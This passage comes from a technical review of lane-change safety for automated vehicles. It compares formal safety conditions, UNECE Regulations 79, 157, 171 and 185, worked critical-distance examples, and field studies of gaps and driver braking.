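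Pek and colleagues applied the check to 556 lane changes that human drivers had made on US Highway 101 in the morning. With a response time of zero, 57 percent passed. The share fell to 55 percent with 0.3 s, which they assume for automated vehicles, and to 40 percent with 1 s, which they assume for people. In the lane changes that failed, the driver was too close to the arriving vehicle, or that vehicle could have closed the gap by accelerating. Pek and colleagues then simulated emergency braking in each case. Every lane change that had passed stayed free of collisions and every one that had failed ended in a collision, so the check is no stricter than its assumptions require.

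They also worked out what the ego vehicle should do if someone breaks the rules during the change:

| What happens | What the ego vehicle does |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead or behind changes lanes as well | It brakes to restore the safe distance within a set time. If that is impossible, it brakes and steers back, provided the old lane is free. Otherwise it makes an emergency stop. |
| A vehicle from another lane moves into its space | It does the same, or accelerates so that the other vehicle ends up behind. If it has not yet entered the affected lane, it cancels the change. |
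| A following driver accelerates to close the gap | It accelerates to keep the distance. If that isn't enough, it steers into the other lane. |

To test these responses, they generated 100 million random lane changes, of which about 60 million passed the check. They then made one other vehicle misbehave in each of those, and about 20 million became unsafe. Vehicles moving in from another lane caused 74 percent of the unsafe cases, and accelerating followers caused 25 percent. The ego vehicle avoided a collision every time and needed an emergency stop in only 0.1 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the ego vehicle can usually recover when a lane change becomes unsafe, though each simulation included only one misbehaving vehicle and the ego vehicle could brake at 8 m/s².

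One of their proposals lets the ego vehicle come closer to the truck than the safe distance before a lane change, which gives it more room to pick up speed. This is permissible only while the new lane is free, so that the vehicle can swerve into it if the truck brakes suddenly. But once the vehicle is too close to avoid the truck by braking, it can no longer abandon the change, even though it is still in its original lane.

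### Edging over the line and waiting

Naumann, Königshof and Stiller (2019) object in *Provably Safe and Smooth Lane Changes in Mixed Traffic* that Pek and colleagues' check makes lane changes impossible in dense traffic. A lane change takes about four seconds, and if the arriving driver may accelerate throughout, the ego vehicle needs a very large gap.

The objection is strongest where traffic moves far below the speed limit. Suppose everyone on a street with a limit of 50 km/h is driving at 5 m/s. In four seconds, the arriving vehicle could accelerate to 55 km/h and come 29 m closer. Naumann and colleagues assume that a human driver responds within 1 s, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² in the meantime and then brakes at 7 m/s² or more, while a vehicle in front brakes at up to 8 m/s². With these values, the arriving vehicle would need another 39 m, so the ego vehicle could enter only with a gap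 of almost 70 m behind it. If the arriving vehicle stays at 5 m/s, the RSS formula gives 10 m. Pek and colleagues let a designer lower the assumed acceleration, but the guarantee then covers only drivers who accelerate no harder than that.

An optional lane change can wait for a better gap. A vehicle that has to turn left at the next junction can't wait long, and it is for such cases that Naumann and colleagues propose a lane change in stages:

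1. The ego vehicle indicates, still in its own lane, beside a gap that leaves the RSS distance to the front vehicle and the arriving vehicle.
2. It moves slowly until it is just over the lane marking.
3. It stays there for two seconds and watches the arriving vehicle.
4. If the arriving vehicle has kept the safe distance all that time, the ego vehicle completes the change. If not, it steers back.

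Before the second step, the software predicts whether the distance will still be safe at the end of the two seconds if the arriving driver holds a constant speed. If the gap is too short, the ego vehicle needs the arriving driver to make room. The software then compares the arriving vehicle's movements with a model of a driver who is making room, and abandons the gap if they don't match after a while. If the gap is large enough to meet the stricter check of Pek and colleagues, the ego vehicle changes lanes without waiting.

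The ego vehicle can return safely to its old lane only if the car behind hasn't closed the gap. Naumann and colleagues therefore propose that a driver must keep a safe distance from a vehicle leaving the lane until it has left completely. They expect drivers to close the gap sooner, once about two thirds of the vehicle is over the marking. So the ego vehicle must stay mainly in its old lane during the two seconds.

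There is little evidence that this works in traffic. Naumann and colleagues tried it in simulation on a model of one street in Karlsruhe, with one cooperative and one uncooperative driver, and present the outcome as a video without measurements. They argue that measurements would only reflect how cooperative the simulated drivers were, and that safety follows from the rules, but they proposed those rules themselves.

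### When must the follower start to keep its distance?

The Vienna Convention demands a safe distance from the vehicle in front, but it doesn't say when a vehicle that is still moving over becomes that vehicle. Each design fills this gap differently:

| Design | The arriving driver must keep a safe distance from the moment when |
|---|---|
| Bozga and Sifakis | the ego vehicle decides to change lanes |
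| Hilscher and colleagues | the ego vehicle reserves the space, just before it moves |
| RSS | the sideways distance becomes unsafe, if the distance along the lane was safe until then |
| Naumann and colleagues | the ego vehicle has been just over the marking for two seconds |
| Pek and colleagues | the ego vehicle is entirely in the lane |

An early moment allows short gaps but requires the arriving driver to notice an indicator or a slight movement. Relying on this is reasonable only if the arriving vehicle is automated and follows the same protocol. Pek and colleagues' late moment requires almost nothing of the driver. The need for extra room is a minor drawback on a fast, free-flowing motorway, but in a queue it prevents the ego vehicle from leaving its lane.

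Naumann and colleagues' proposal is the most practical for mixed traffic because the vehicle tests the other driver's reaction instead of assuming one. But a driver who has kept back for two seconds may still accelerate in the third, when the ego vehicle is halfway over and the car behind it in the old lane may already have moved up. Waiting makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### One abandoned lane change

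In the worked example, the arriving vehicle drives 5 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, and the safe distance behind the ego vehicle is 70 m with Naumann and colleagues' values. If the ego vehicle takes one second to reach the marking and then waits there for two, the arriving vehicle comes 15 m closer, so it must be at least 85 m behind at the start.

Suppose it is 100 m behind, and the ego vehicle starts to move over. When it reaches the marking, the arriving driver decides to get past first and accelerates at 1.5 m/s² up to the speed limit of 33.3 m/s:

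| Time | Ego vehicle | Speed of the arriving vehicle | Distance between them | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | starts to move over | 30.0 m/s | 100 m | 70 m |
| 1.0 s | is just over the marking and waits | 30.0 m/s | 95 m | 70 m |
| 2.0 s | waits | 31.5 m/s | 89 m | 79 m |
| 2.7 s | steers back | 32.6 m/s | 84 m | 85 m |
| 4.7 s | is back in the middle of its lane | 33.3 m/s | 68 m | not needed |

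The safe distance depends on the square of the arriving vehicle's speed, so it grows faster than the gap shrinks. By the end, the ego vehicle is back in its lane with 68 m to spare, and no vehicle has had to brake.

Now suppose that the arriving driver holds 30 m/s for the two seconds and only then accelerates. The gap is 85 m, so the ego vehicle continues and is entirely in the new lane two seconds later. The arriving vehicle is now 72 m behind at 33 m/s, where the safe distance would be 88 m. If the ego vehicle then made an emergency stop at 8 m/s², a driver who took one second to respond would have to brake at 7 m/s², which is only just within what Naumann and colleagues expect of drivers. If the arriving driver could be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s², the rate in the RSS example values, the safe distance at the start would be 129 m instead of 70 m, and the ego vehicle would not have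 started to move over.

The required distance to the front vehicle depends even more on hard braking. Naumann and colleagues assume a response time of 0.1 s for the ego vehicle, so it may drive 9 m behind the front vehicle at 90 km/h. It covers that distance in about a third of a second, and on a wet road it would be far too close.

The abandoned change also suggests that a vehicle might often turn back unnecessarily. The distance was one metre too short, and completing the change would have led to a collision only if the ego vehicle had also had to brake hard within the next few seconds. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) describes the same difficulty for lane changes that vehicles arrange by radio. The software should detect early that a lane change will fail, but it shouldn't cancel one that could still succeed, and traffic can make a manoeuvre impossible at one moment and possible again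 shortly afterwards. The paper's solution is to cancel when the vehicle no longer has a reason to change lanes, although that reason can also disappear and return within seconds.

### Proving each stage separately

A vehicle can also avoid starting a manoeuvre that it will have to abandon. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS to manoeuvres that have a goal, and proves them stage by stage. Hasuo compares the condition of an RSS rule to the entry condition of a computer program, which guarantees that the program runs correctly if it is true at the start. The extension applies this comparison literally by treating each stage as a program.

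*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* uses a logic in which a statement links an entry condition and a program to a goal and a safety condition. The statement is valid if the program, started when the entry condition holds, always finishes, reaches the goal and never breaks the safety condition on the way. Two stages fit together when the goal of the earlier stage is the entry condition of the later one. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that proving each stage then proves the whole sequence.

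Hasuo and colleagues find the entry conditions by working backwards from the end of the manoeuvre. Take the car that has to cross two lanes and stop at a fixed place on the hard shoulder. Suppose it drives at 25 m/s, takes three seconds for each lane change, and brakes only after reaching the shoulder. It needs 92 m to stop, so it must reach the shoulder at least 92 m before the stopping place, begin the last lane change at least 167 m before it, and begin the previous lane change at least 242 m before it. Each stage also needs safe distances from the other vehicles, and the car may have to pass either in front of or behind one of them. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* notes that the stages therefore form a tree instead of a simple sequence.

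If the first entry condition holds before the car leaves its lane, the remaining stages can therefore succeed as long as other drivers behave as the rule assumes. The car in this example wouldn't start a lane change at 25 m/s when it is 200 m from the stopping place. It would first have to slow down or look for a different place to stop.

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves that a lane can stay safe while cars enter and leave it. Its cruise control may accelerate only if a distance condition holds, which can be rearranged into the RSS formula that Mobileye published six years later. A car may enter a lane only if it is at a safe distance from both the car ahead and the car behind. It may leave at any time, because if the car behind can stop behind it, and it can stop behind the car ahead, then the car behind can also stop behind the car ahead.

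In their model, a car changing lanes counts as being in both lanes until it has finished. Drivers behind it in the old lane must still keep their distance, and leaving the new lane is always safe, so the car can abandon the change at any moment until it gives up the old lane. This is the clearest answer to the problem of the single switch, but it depends on drivers in the old lane not closing the gap early.

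The entry test leaves out the response time. With the RSS example values of 4 and 8 m/s², the arriving vehicle in the worked example would need to be only 73 m behind. Loos and colleagues can omit the response time because, in their model, every car's controller runs immediately after another car has entered. A driver who needs one second to notice the ego vehicle travels another 30 m in that time, so an engineer should add this distance to the gap.

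They also warn against making room by having the ego vehicle ask the car ahead to speed up and the car behind to slow down. If two vehicles do this at the same time with one car between them, that car is asked to speed up and slow down at once. A design that asks for help by radio, such as that of Lin and colleagues, needs a rule for this case.

### Controllers that a computer derives

Researchers wrote all the protocols above by hand and proved them afterwards. Software can also derive the controller from a description of what must not happen. Bochmann and colleagues start with every combination of states that two cars can reach and mark those in which reserved stretches overlap. They then remove each step by which a car could enter a marked combination. They also remove any combination from which an event outside the controller's influence could lead to a marked one, and repeat this until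 nothing more needs removing. The remaining combinations and steps form the most permissive safe controller.

When Bochmann and colleagues applied this method to the simple protocol without claims and let cars act simultaneously, it had to remove every reservation, so no car could change lanes. With claims included, it produced almost the same controller that Hilscher and colleagues had designed by hand. Bochmann and colleagues point out that a derived controller may be safe but too restricted to be useful.

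Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, derived a lane-change function and several other planners. Krook found that the approach works, but that it is hard to foresee how several required properties will interact and hard to inspect the result. Krook still considers it promising, because the alternative is to test a planner in traffic for 255 million miles without an accident.

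The EU-funded project CertiLane is meant to turn such methods into a product. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aims to build an automatic lane-change planner and controller from formal rules, with computer-checkable evidence of safety and timing. The planned software includes monitors that run while the vehicle drives. The team plans to test it in a driving simulator, then on a scaled-down road and finally on a full vehicle, and to license it to carmakers and their suppliers. The team also promises to state its operating assumptions explicitly, so it will have to specify from what moment it expects an arriving driver to make room.

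## Limits on how hard the following driver may be made to brake

A safety condition that allows for emergency braking by the vehicle in front and a careless driver behind requires a larger gap than a busy road usually offers. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared the gaps drivers merged into on US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:35 in the morning with the gap an automated vehicle would need to merge from an on-ramp with guaranteed safety.

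The first calculation assumes a worst case in which the front vehicle brakes to a standstill while the ego vehicle merges, and the arriving driver accelerates at 3 m/s² for 2.5 seconds before noticing the ego vehicle and braking. The ego vehicle responds after 0.83 seconds, the mean response time an earlier study found for automated vehicles. Every vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², and the calculation subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, as RSS does. The gap includes the ego vehicle's length of 4 m. A second calculation assumes that the arriving driver holds a constant speed until braking.

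| Time | Speed of traffic | Observed gap | Gap needed in the worst case | Gap needed if the arriving driver doesn't accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50–8:05 | 48 km/h | 43 m | 94 m | 52 m |
| 8:05–8:20 | 41 km/h | 36 m | 84 m | 46 m |
| 8:20–8:35 | 35 km/h | 27 m | 76 m | 41 m |

The worst case is harsh because it assumes the driver overlooks the merging car for 2.5 seconds and accelerates throughout. In the first interval, that acceleration alone accounts for 41 m. Without the acceleration, the result depends heavily on the response time. With the mean of 1.3 seconds that Savolainen and colleagues report, the gaps in the last column would shrink to about 36, 33 and 30 m, and the observed gaps would be long enough in the first two intervals.

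Shetty and colleagues conclude that an automated vehicle can't guarantee a safe merge in such traffic unless the vehicles agree on the merge by radio. UN vehicle regulations instead allow the automated vehicle to make the following driver slow down, but limit how hard that driver may have to brake.

### The critical distance, term by term

The required-deceleration form of the clearance condition assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its speed after the lane change, so the following driver only has to slow to that speed.

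The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the regulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) contains the formula for the critical distance S. With v_r as the arriving vehicle's speed and v_e as the ego vehicle's, it is

S = (v_r − v_e)·t_B + (v_r − v_e)²/(2a) + v_e·t_G

The terms follow the arriving vehicle through the lane change:

- During the delay t_B, the arriving driver doesn't brake, and the gap shrinks by the speed difference every second.
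- The driver then brakes at the rate a until the speeds match. The speed difference falls evenly to zero, so the gap shrinks by the same amount as the stopping distance from a speed of v_r − v_e.
- When the speeds match, the ego vehicle must still be ahead by the distance it covers in the time t_G.

Regulation 79 sets t_B to 0.4 seconds, a to 3 m/s² and t_G to 1 second. In the worked example, where the arriving vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle at 25 m/s, the three terms are 2.0, 4.2 and 25 m, so the critical distance is 31 m. The arriving driver brakes for 1.7 seconds at 3 m/s², which is slightly less than the 3.4 m/s² that US road designers consider comfortable.

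The middle term is Rizaldi and colleagues' formula for a rear vehicle that brakes harder than the one in front, with the front vehicle's braking rate set to zero. The critical distance therefore does not account for braking by the ego vehicle.

The critical distance includes the square of the speed difference, so a slow ego vehicle needs much more room behind it. If it changes lanes at 15 m/s instead of 25 m/s, the critical distance grows from 31 to 59 m. The full-stop condition requires the same distance behind the ego vehicle in both cases. Under the UN rule, an ego vehicle can therefore use many more gaps if it accelerates before changing lanes.

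### The constants in the three regulations

Regulation 79 covers lane changes that the driver commands by switching on the indicator. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h until it asks the driver to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that steer and control the speed while the driver remains responsible. Regulation 79 gives the calculation as a formula, and the other two describe it in words.

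| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 157 | Regulation 157, when no driver takes over | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rate a | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Delay t_B | 0.4 s | 0.4 or 1.4 s | 0, 0.4 or 1.4 s | 0.4 or 1.4 s |
| Remaining time gap t_G | 1 s | 1 s | 0.5 or 1 s | 1 s |
| Critical distance in the worked example | 31 m | 31 or 36 m | 16 to 35 m | 31 or 36 m |

The delay starts when the ego vehicle's front tyre touches the inside edge of the lane marking under Regulation 79, and when the tyre crosses the outside edge under the two newer regulations.

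In the newer regulations, the shorter delay of 0.4 seconds applies only if the ego vehicle has already been moving sideways for at least a second and its sensors have detected the full width of the arriving vehicle during that time. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds. When the shorter delay applies, the arriving driver has presumably been able to see the ego vehicle move for that second, so in both cases the driver has 1.4 seconds to start braking after first being able to see the movement. This is close to the measured mean response time of 1.3 seconds.

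The third column of the table applies when the driver ignores the request to take over, or after a severe failure. The car then brings itself to a stop and may cross lanes to reach the hard shoulder. The remaining time gap may be as short as half a second when the car moves towards the hard shoulder or a lane for slower traffic. The regulation permits these lane changes only where they reduce the overall risk, for example when the car would otherwise stop in a lane full of traffic.

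For ordinary lane changes, 3 m/s² is an upper limit. Regulation 157 also requires the ego vehicle to aim not to slow the arriving vehicle at all, particularly in non-urgent lane changes such as overtaking a slower vehicle. Regulation 171 has a similar clause for lane changes that the car proposes and the driver confirms. This requirement has little effect in the worked example because the front vehicle drives at 25 m/s, and the arriving driver will soon have to slow to that speed anyway. The lane change only makes the braking happen earlier.

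The wording also differs in strength. Under Regulation 157, the ego vehicle "shall not" cause harder braking. Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to design the system not to do so. The introduction reserves this wording for requirements that inspectors can verify more easily from the design than from the vehicle's performance.

### Arriving vehicles that are very fast or out of sight

Regulation 79 has a weakness on roads without a speed limit, because it treats any arriving vehicle faster than 130 km/h as driving at 130 km/h. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the arriving vehicle at 50 m/s (180 km/h). The formula then requires a gap of only 50 m. After the 0.4-second delay before braking, 40 m remain, and the arriving driver must brake at 7.8 m/s² to avoid a collision. The newer regulations contain no such cap for a vehicle that the system has detected.

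The sensors may also detect no arriving vehicle because it is still too far away. The system must then assume that one is just beyond the reach of its rear sensors and driving fast. The lane change is permitted only if that reach is at least the critical distance for the assumed speed. For an ego vehicle at 25 m/s on a road with a limit of 120 km/h, the rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Assumed speed of the unseen vehicle | Rear view needed |
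|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171, driver starts the lane change | the limit, at most 130 km/h: 120 km/h | 40 m |
| Regulation 171, driver confirms the car's proposal | the limit plus 10 percent, at most 130 km/h: 130 km/h | 50 m |
| Regulation 79 | 130 km/h, or the country's general limit if that is lower | 50 m |
| Regulation 157 | the limit plus 30 km/h, at most 160 km/h: 150 km/h | 78 m |

The assumed speed is highest where no human supervises the lane change. A driver who checks the mirror may spot a fast car that the sensors miss, but automated lane keeping does not require the driver to check.

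Regulation 79 turns the same calculation into a minimum speed. The rear sensors must reach at least 55 m, tested with an approaching motorcycle. A car whose sensors reach exactly 55 m may normally change lanes only above 23.5 m/s (85 km/h), because at lower speeds a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h from beyond that range would have to brake too hard. The system may change lanes at a lower speed if it has detected another vehicle in the target lane within sensor range and that vehicle doesn't make the situation critical. This makes sense because the detected vehicle is between the car and any faster vehicle behind.

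### The worked example and what the short distance gives up

The critical distance applies when the tyre reaches the marking. Regulations 79 and 171 require the indicator to flash for at least three seconds before that, although Regulation 171 allows a shorter time where national rules do. In three seconds, the arriving vehicle in the example comes 15 m closer, so with a delay of 1.4 seconds it must be at least 51 m behind when the ego vehicle switches on its indicator.

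| Condition | Required distance behind the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| Full stop (Bozga and Sifakis) | 163 m |
| RSS, human arriving driver (1.3 s) | 134 m |
| RSS, automated arriving vehicle (0.3 s) | 87 m |
| UN critical distance, when the indicator starts | 46 or 51 m |
| UN critical distance, at the lane marking | 31 or 36 m |

The formula doesn't cover the gap to the front vehicle, which Regulation 157 leaves to national traffic rules above 60 km/h. With a time gap of two seconds, the ego vehicle needs 50 m ahead and 36 m behind, a total of 86 m. In the random traffic assumed earlier, more than two in five gaps are at least that long, compared with one in eleven that are long enough for the full-stop condition.

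The rule also fits the slow traffic that Shetty and colleagues studied. Below 60 km/h, Regulation 157 prescribes a time gap to the vehicle ahead that rises from 1.3 seconds at 30 km/h to 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h. If all three vehicles drive at the same speed and the ego vehicle is 4 m long, it needs a total gap of about 37, 31 and 27 m in the three intervals. The observed gaps were 43, 36 and 27 m, so an ego vehicle that obeyed the regulation could have used all of them. An ego vehicle that merged more slowly than the surrounding traffic would have needed a larger gap.

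In return, the arriving driver gets little protection if the ego vehicle brakes hard. In the example, the two vehicles end up 25 m apart at 25 m/s. If the ego vehicle then makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking equally hard, but only by responding within one second. With a response time of 1.3 seconds, the vehicles collide with a speed difference of 37 km/h.

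Regulation 171 reduces this risk by restricting the ego vehicle's own braking. A system that intends to slow down during the lane change must include this in the calculation, and it may brake at no more than 2 m/s² unless a collision is imminent. If the ego vehicle brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and the arriving driver at 3 m/s², the speed difference shrinks by only 1 m/s every second, and the distance needed at the lane marking rises from 36 to about 48 m. If the vehicle behind is still too close at the end of the lane change, the system must wait at least two seconds before braking harder, except for reasons such as a red light or the danger of a collision.

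Regulation 79 requires the system to cancel a lane change if the situation becomes critical before the tyre reaches the lane marking, but has no such requirement for the rest of the manoeuvre. In that respect it resembles the single check of Bozga and Sifakis. Regulation 157 allows the car to abandon a lane change after crossing the marking and steer back if traffic permits.

Regulation 157 also covers two vehicles trying to move into the same place in a middle lane from opposite sides. The system must judge from indicators and movements whether a vehicle in the lane beyond is about to enter the middle lane. If its sensors can't read an indicator, the car generally may not start the lane change while another vehicle is in that area, unless the other vehicle's movement clearly doesn't conflict with its own.

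### Assisted lane changes on a motorway near Nashville

The UN rules bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them, such as Japan and EU members. Cars sold in the United States don't have to meet them, so a test there can show how manufacturers choose the distance when no regulation sets it. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* reports such a test, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University ran in autumn 2024.

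The researchers drove six cars with recent assistance systems along four miles of Interstate 24 in ordinary traffic for a week. On this road, five of the cars could change lanes by themselves, while the sixth had this function blocked. In the safety tests, one car made assisted lane changes while another test car drove close by in the target lane. Every car had a safety driver, and satellite positioning recorded the cars' movements.

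The team identified 692 lane changes, some made by human drivers and some by the systems. In 161 of them, another test car was less than 100 m behind in the target lane. Only three of the cars, called A, B and C, had enough of these cases for the team to judge their safety margins.

All three systems and human drivers started some lane changes inside the critical distance of Regulation 171, though Car C kept the distance more often than the other two cars. The study used the longer delay of 1.4 seconds and measured the distance when the car began to move sideways. This is fair if the sideways movement starts one second before the tyre reaches the marking, because it is then equivalent to using 0.4 seconds at the marking. If the car drifts towards the marking for longer, the arriving vehicle comes closer than this comparison allows for, and the study judges the system too leniently.

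Car A carried out the lane change that the study's safety model, which simulates an attentive driver in the vehicle behind, rated as hard. The real driver behind braked at more than 3 m/s², the only time this happened in an assisted lane change. The people in the cars felt that the situation was unsafe, and the team didn't try to repeat it on a public road. This was a single event, but the systems behaved very consistently across lane changes, so the team assumes that car A does the same when its owners drive it.

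In the other cases, drivers braked gently or hardly at all, and less often than the simulation predicted. The study attributes this to a habit of accepting a short gap for a while after someone moves in. This makes a short gap look harmless as long as the vehicle in front doesn't brake. The safety drivers also knew they were in a test and probably reacted sooner than ordinary drivers would.

### How often human drivers keep the distance

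Human drivers often leave less room when changing lanes than the regulations require of automated vehicles. In *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues examined 7,832 lane changes filmed by drones on German motorways near Cologne. In 43 percent of them, when the car changing lanes crossed the marking, the vehicle behind was closer than Regulation 157 would allow, even with the shorter delay of 0.4 seconds.

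Such lane changes may also slow traffic down. Among recordings with more than 15 vehicles per kilometre of lane, flow was lower in those where over half of the lane changes broke the regulatory distance. In one recording, a car cut in, the driver behind braked, and a wave of braking travelled back through the lane. Mattas and colleagues point out that congestion could also cause these lane changes, because drivers in a jam may become impatient and take shorter gaps.

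To separate the two, Mattas and colleagues simulated the most congested recording, which covered a 434 m stretch for about 20 minutes. The automated vehicles drove like all the others, except that they did not change lanes when the follower was closer than the critical distance. The researchers raised the share of automated vehicles from zero to 100 percent in steps of 20 percentage points and ran each setting 30 times.

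Density fell once one vehicle in five obeyed the rule, and average speed rose sharply as the share grew. Flow increased only slightly because the simulation fixed the number of arriving vehicles. The average number of lane changes stayed about the same. Each vehicle rejected more gaps, but gaps were longer in traffic with fewer braking waves.

This result is encouraging for the regulation, but the simulation included only lane changes that drivers make for convenience, so a car could always wait. It didn't cover vehicles that must leave their lane before a junction, the case Naumann and colleagues raised in their objection, or vehicles merging from a ramp that ends. The simulated stretch of road was also short, and the result comes from one model of how drivers follow and change lanes.

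### The rules in late 2026

The three regulations keep changing. A Council of the EU document lists modifications to all of them among the proposals for the June 2026 meeting of the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that votes on them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the forum's working party supported a further change in September to Regulation 157's rules on how manufacturers manage safety after approval. The constants above are from the 2018, 2023 and 2024 texts, so a manufacturer needs to check them against the amendments in force when it applies for approval.

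In June 2026 the forum also approved Regulation No. 185, for vehicles that drive themselves without a driver. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries that apply the regulations have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In early December 2026 it was therefore still legally a draft, although news outlets had reported it as adopted.

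The new rules mainly impose a general duty. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft of a parallel global regulation requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. One proposed amendment to the parallel regulation sets a braking rate of 4 m/s², but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this rate applies to the vehicle's fallback when it must end the journey and does not limit the braking of a driver behind.

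Regulation 185 also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the United Kingdom's proposed guidance on this rule. Under that guidance, a vehicle that joins from an on-ramp would not break the rule merely because others have to adapt their speed. The summary gives no figure for how much they may have to adapt.

A second British proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do. It allows different methods, including comparison with a model of a reference driver. One manufacturer could adopt the critical distance of Regulation 157, while another could derive a shorter one from its own driver model. Given the German recordings, a manufacturer that took ordinary drivers as its standard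 could justify many lane changes that Regulation 157 forbids.

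## Braking strength, response time, speeding and limited sight

However a manufacturer defines its competent and careful driver, it has to choose values for how hard vehicles brake, how soon drivers react, how fast they drive and how far the ego vehicle can see. Values that are too cautious only make the ego vehicle wait longer, but values that are too optimistic let it enter a gap that is too short.

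### Braking strength

A safe estimate of the gap needed between two vehicles assumes that the rear one brakes weakly and the front one brakes hard. In a lane change, the ego vehicle follows one vehicle and leads another, so it needs two estimates of its own braking strength. It should use the low estimate when it checks the gap to the vehicle ahead and the high one when it checks the gap to the vehicle behind.

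The maximum braking assumed for the vehicle in front is partly a design choice when that vehicle is automated. If its software never brakes harder than 5 m/s² just after a lane change, the RSS distance for a human driver approaching from behind falls from 134 to 111 m. The software can keep to this limit only until something ahead, such as a crash, calls for harder braking. Full-stop conditions avoid the issue because they treat the vehicle in front as standing still, so they need only the minimum braking assumed for the vehicle behind.

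How weak the assumed braking should be depends on the road's grip, the slope and the vehicle. On a 5 percent descent, gravity reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The table's rates for the wet road, the truck and the ice are round, illustrative values, and actual rates vary widely with the road and vehicle.

| Situation | Braking rate | Stop from 50 km/h | Stop from 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
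| Emergency stop, dry road | 8 m/s² | 12 m | 39 m |
| Emergency stop, wet road | 5 m/s² | 19 m | 63 m |
| Design rate | 3.4 m/s² | 28 m | 92 m |
| Design rate on a 5 percent descent | 2.9 m/s² | 33 m | 107 m |
| Loaded truck, controlled stop | 2.5 m/s² | 39 m | 125 m |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 96 m | 313 m |

A design deceleration of 3.4 m/s² allows for rain, since drivers can keep control at that rate on a wet road, but not for ice. The ego vehicle would have to slow from 90 to 49 km/h to be able to stop within 92 m on the icy road in the table.

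Rain affects relative-braking conditions more. If a wet road halves both RSS example rates, to 2 and 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 93 m behind the front vehicle instead of 50 m. The formula subtracts one braking distance from another, and halving the rates doubles both distances and therefore their difference. The UN critical distance changes least, because the arriving driver only has to slow by 5 m/s. In the worked example, it grows from 31 to 40 m when braking falls from 3 to 1 m/s². A car that kept using 3 m/s² on ice would therefore leave a gap only 9 m too short, provided it didn't have to brake itself.

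The software can choose braking rates to suit the situation. Breşug (2021), in *Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*, assumes that a vehicle can estimate other vehicles' braking ability from their class, such as motorbike, car or truck, or from the friction of the road surface. Misclassifying a vehicle matters most when it is behind the ego vehicle. If the software mistakes the loaded truck in the table for a car, it reserves 92 m for a vehicle that needs 125 m.

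For the vehicle in front, the danger is underestimating how hard it can brake. Slides on a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022) quote a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake no harder than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² increases the RSS distance to the front vehicle from 50 to 58 m.

Recorded traffic can suggest a much lower figure for maximum braking. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, analysed almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen with a limit of 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than 2.0 m/s², and they used this highest observed value as the bound.

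At 50 km/h, RSS requires a gap of 18 m if the front vehicle may brake at 8 m/s². If it may brake at only 2.0 m/s², RSS requires no gap, but this result is meaningless because the formula is valid only if the front vehicle brakes harder than the rear one. The hardest braking in a set of recordings is a sensible bound on what a driver should expect only if the recordings are long enough to include emergency stops, and three hours of calm traffic probably contain none.

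### Response time

Underestimating the response time always makes the gap too short, by at least 3 m for every tenth of a second at 30 m/s.

Shetty and colleagues put the reaction time of human drivers between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds. This includes recognising the danger, moving the foot to the pedal and waiting for the brakes to act. In the worked example, the RSS distance for the arriving vehicle is 106 m at 0.7 seconds and 195 m at 2.5 seconds. The ego vehicle can't determine how quickly the driver behind it will react, so a designer who plans for the measured mean of 1.3 seconds leaves many drivers too little time.

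Engineers can measure the ego vehicle's response time directly. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* describes how researchers in Ulm did this in 500 simulation runs, making an obstacle appear in front of the vehicle and timing how long its software took to react. They compared a vehicle that plans its path on board with one that saves on-board computing power by sending the planning to a server over a mobile network. In 99 percent of cases, the vehicle planning on board reacted within 0.319 seconds and the one using the server within 0.450 seconds.

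If the ego vehicle follows the front vehicle at 25 m/s, the RSS distance is 51 m with planning on board and 56 m with planning on the server. The system uses this difference to decide where to plan. When the gap becomes too short for the server's slower response, the ego vehicle starts its own planner at a low update rate, which cuts the switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. If the gap then becomes too short even for the on-board response plus the switching time, the ego vehicle takes over planning and brakes.

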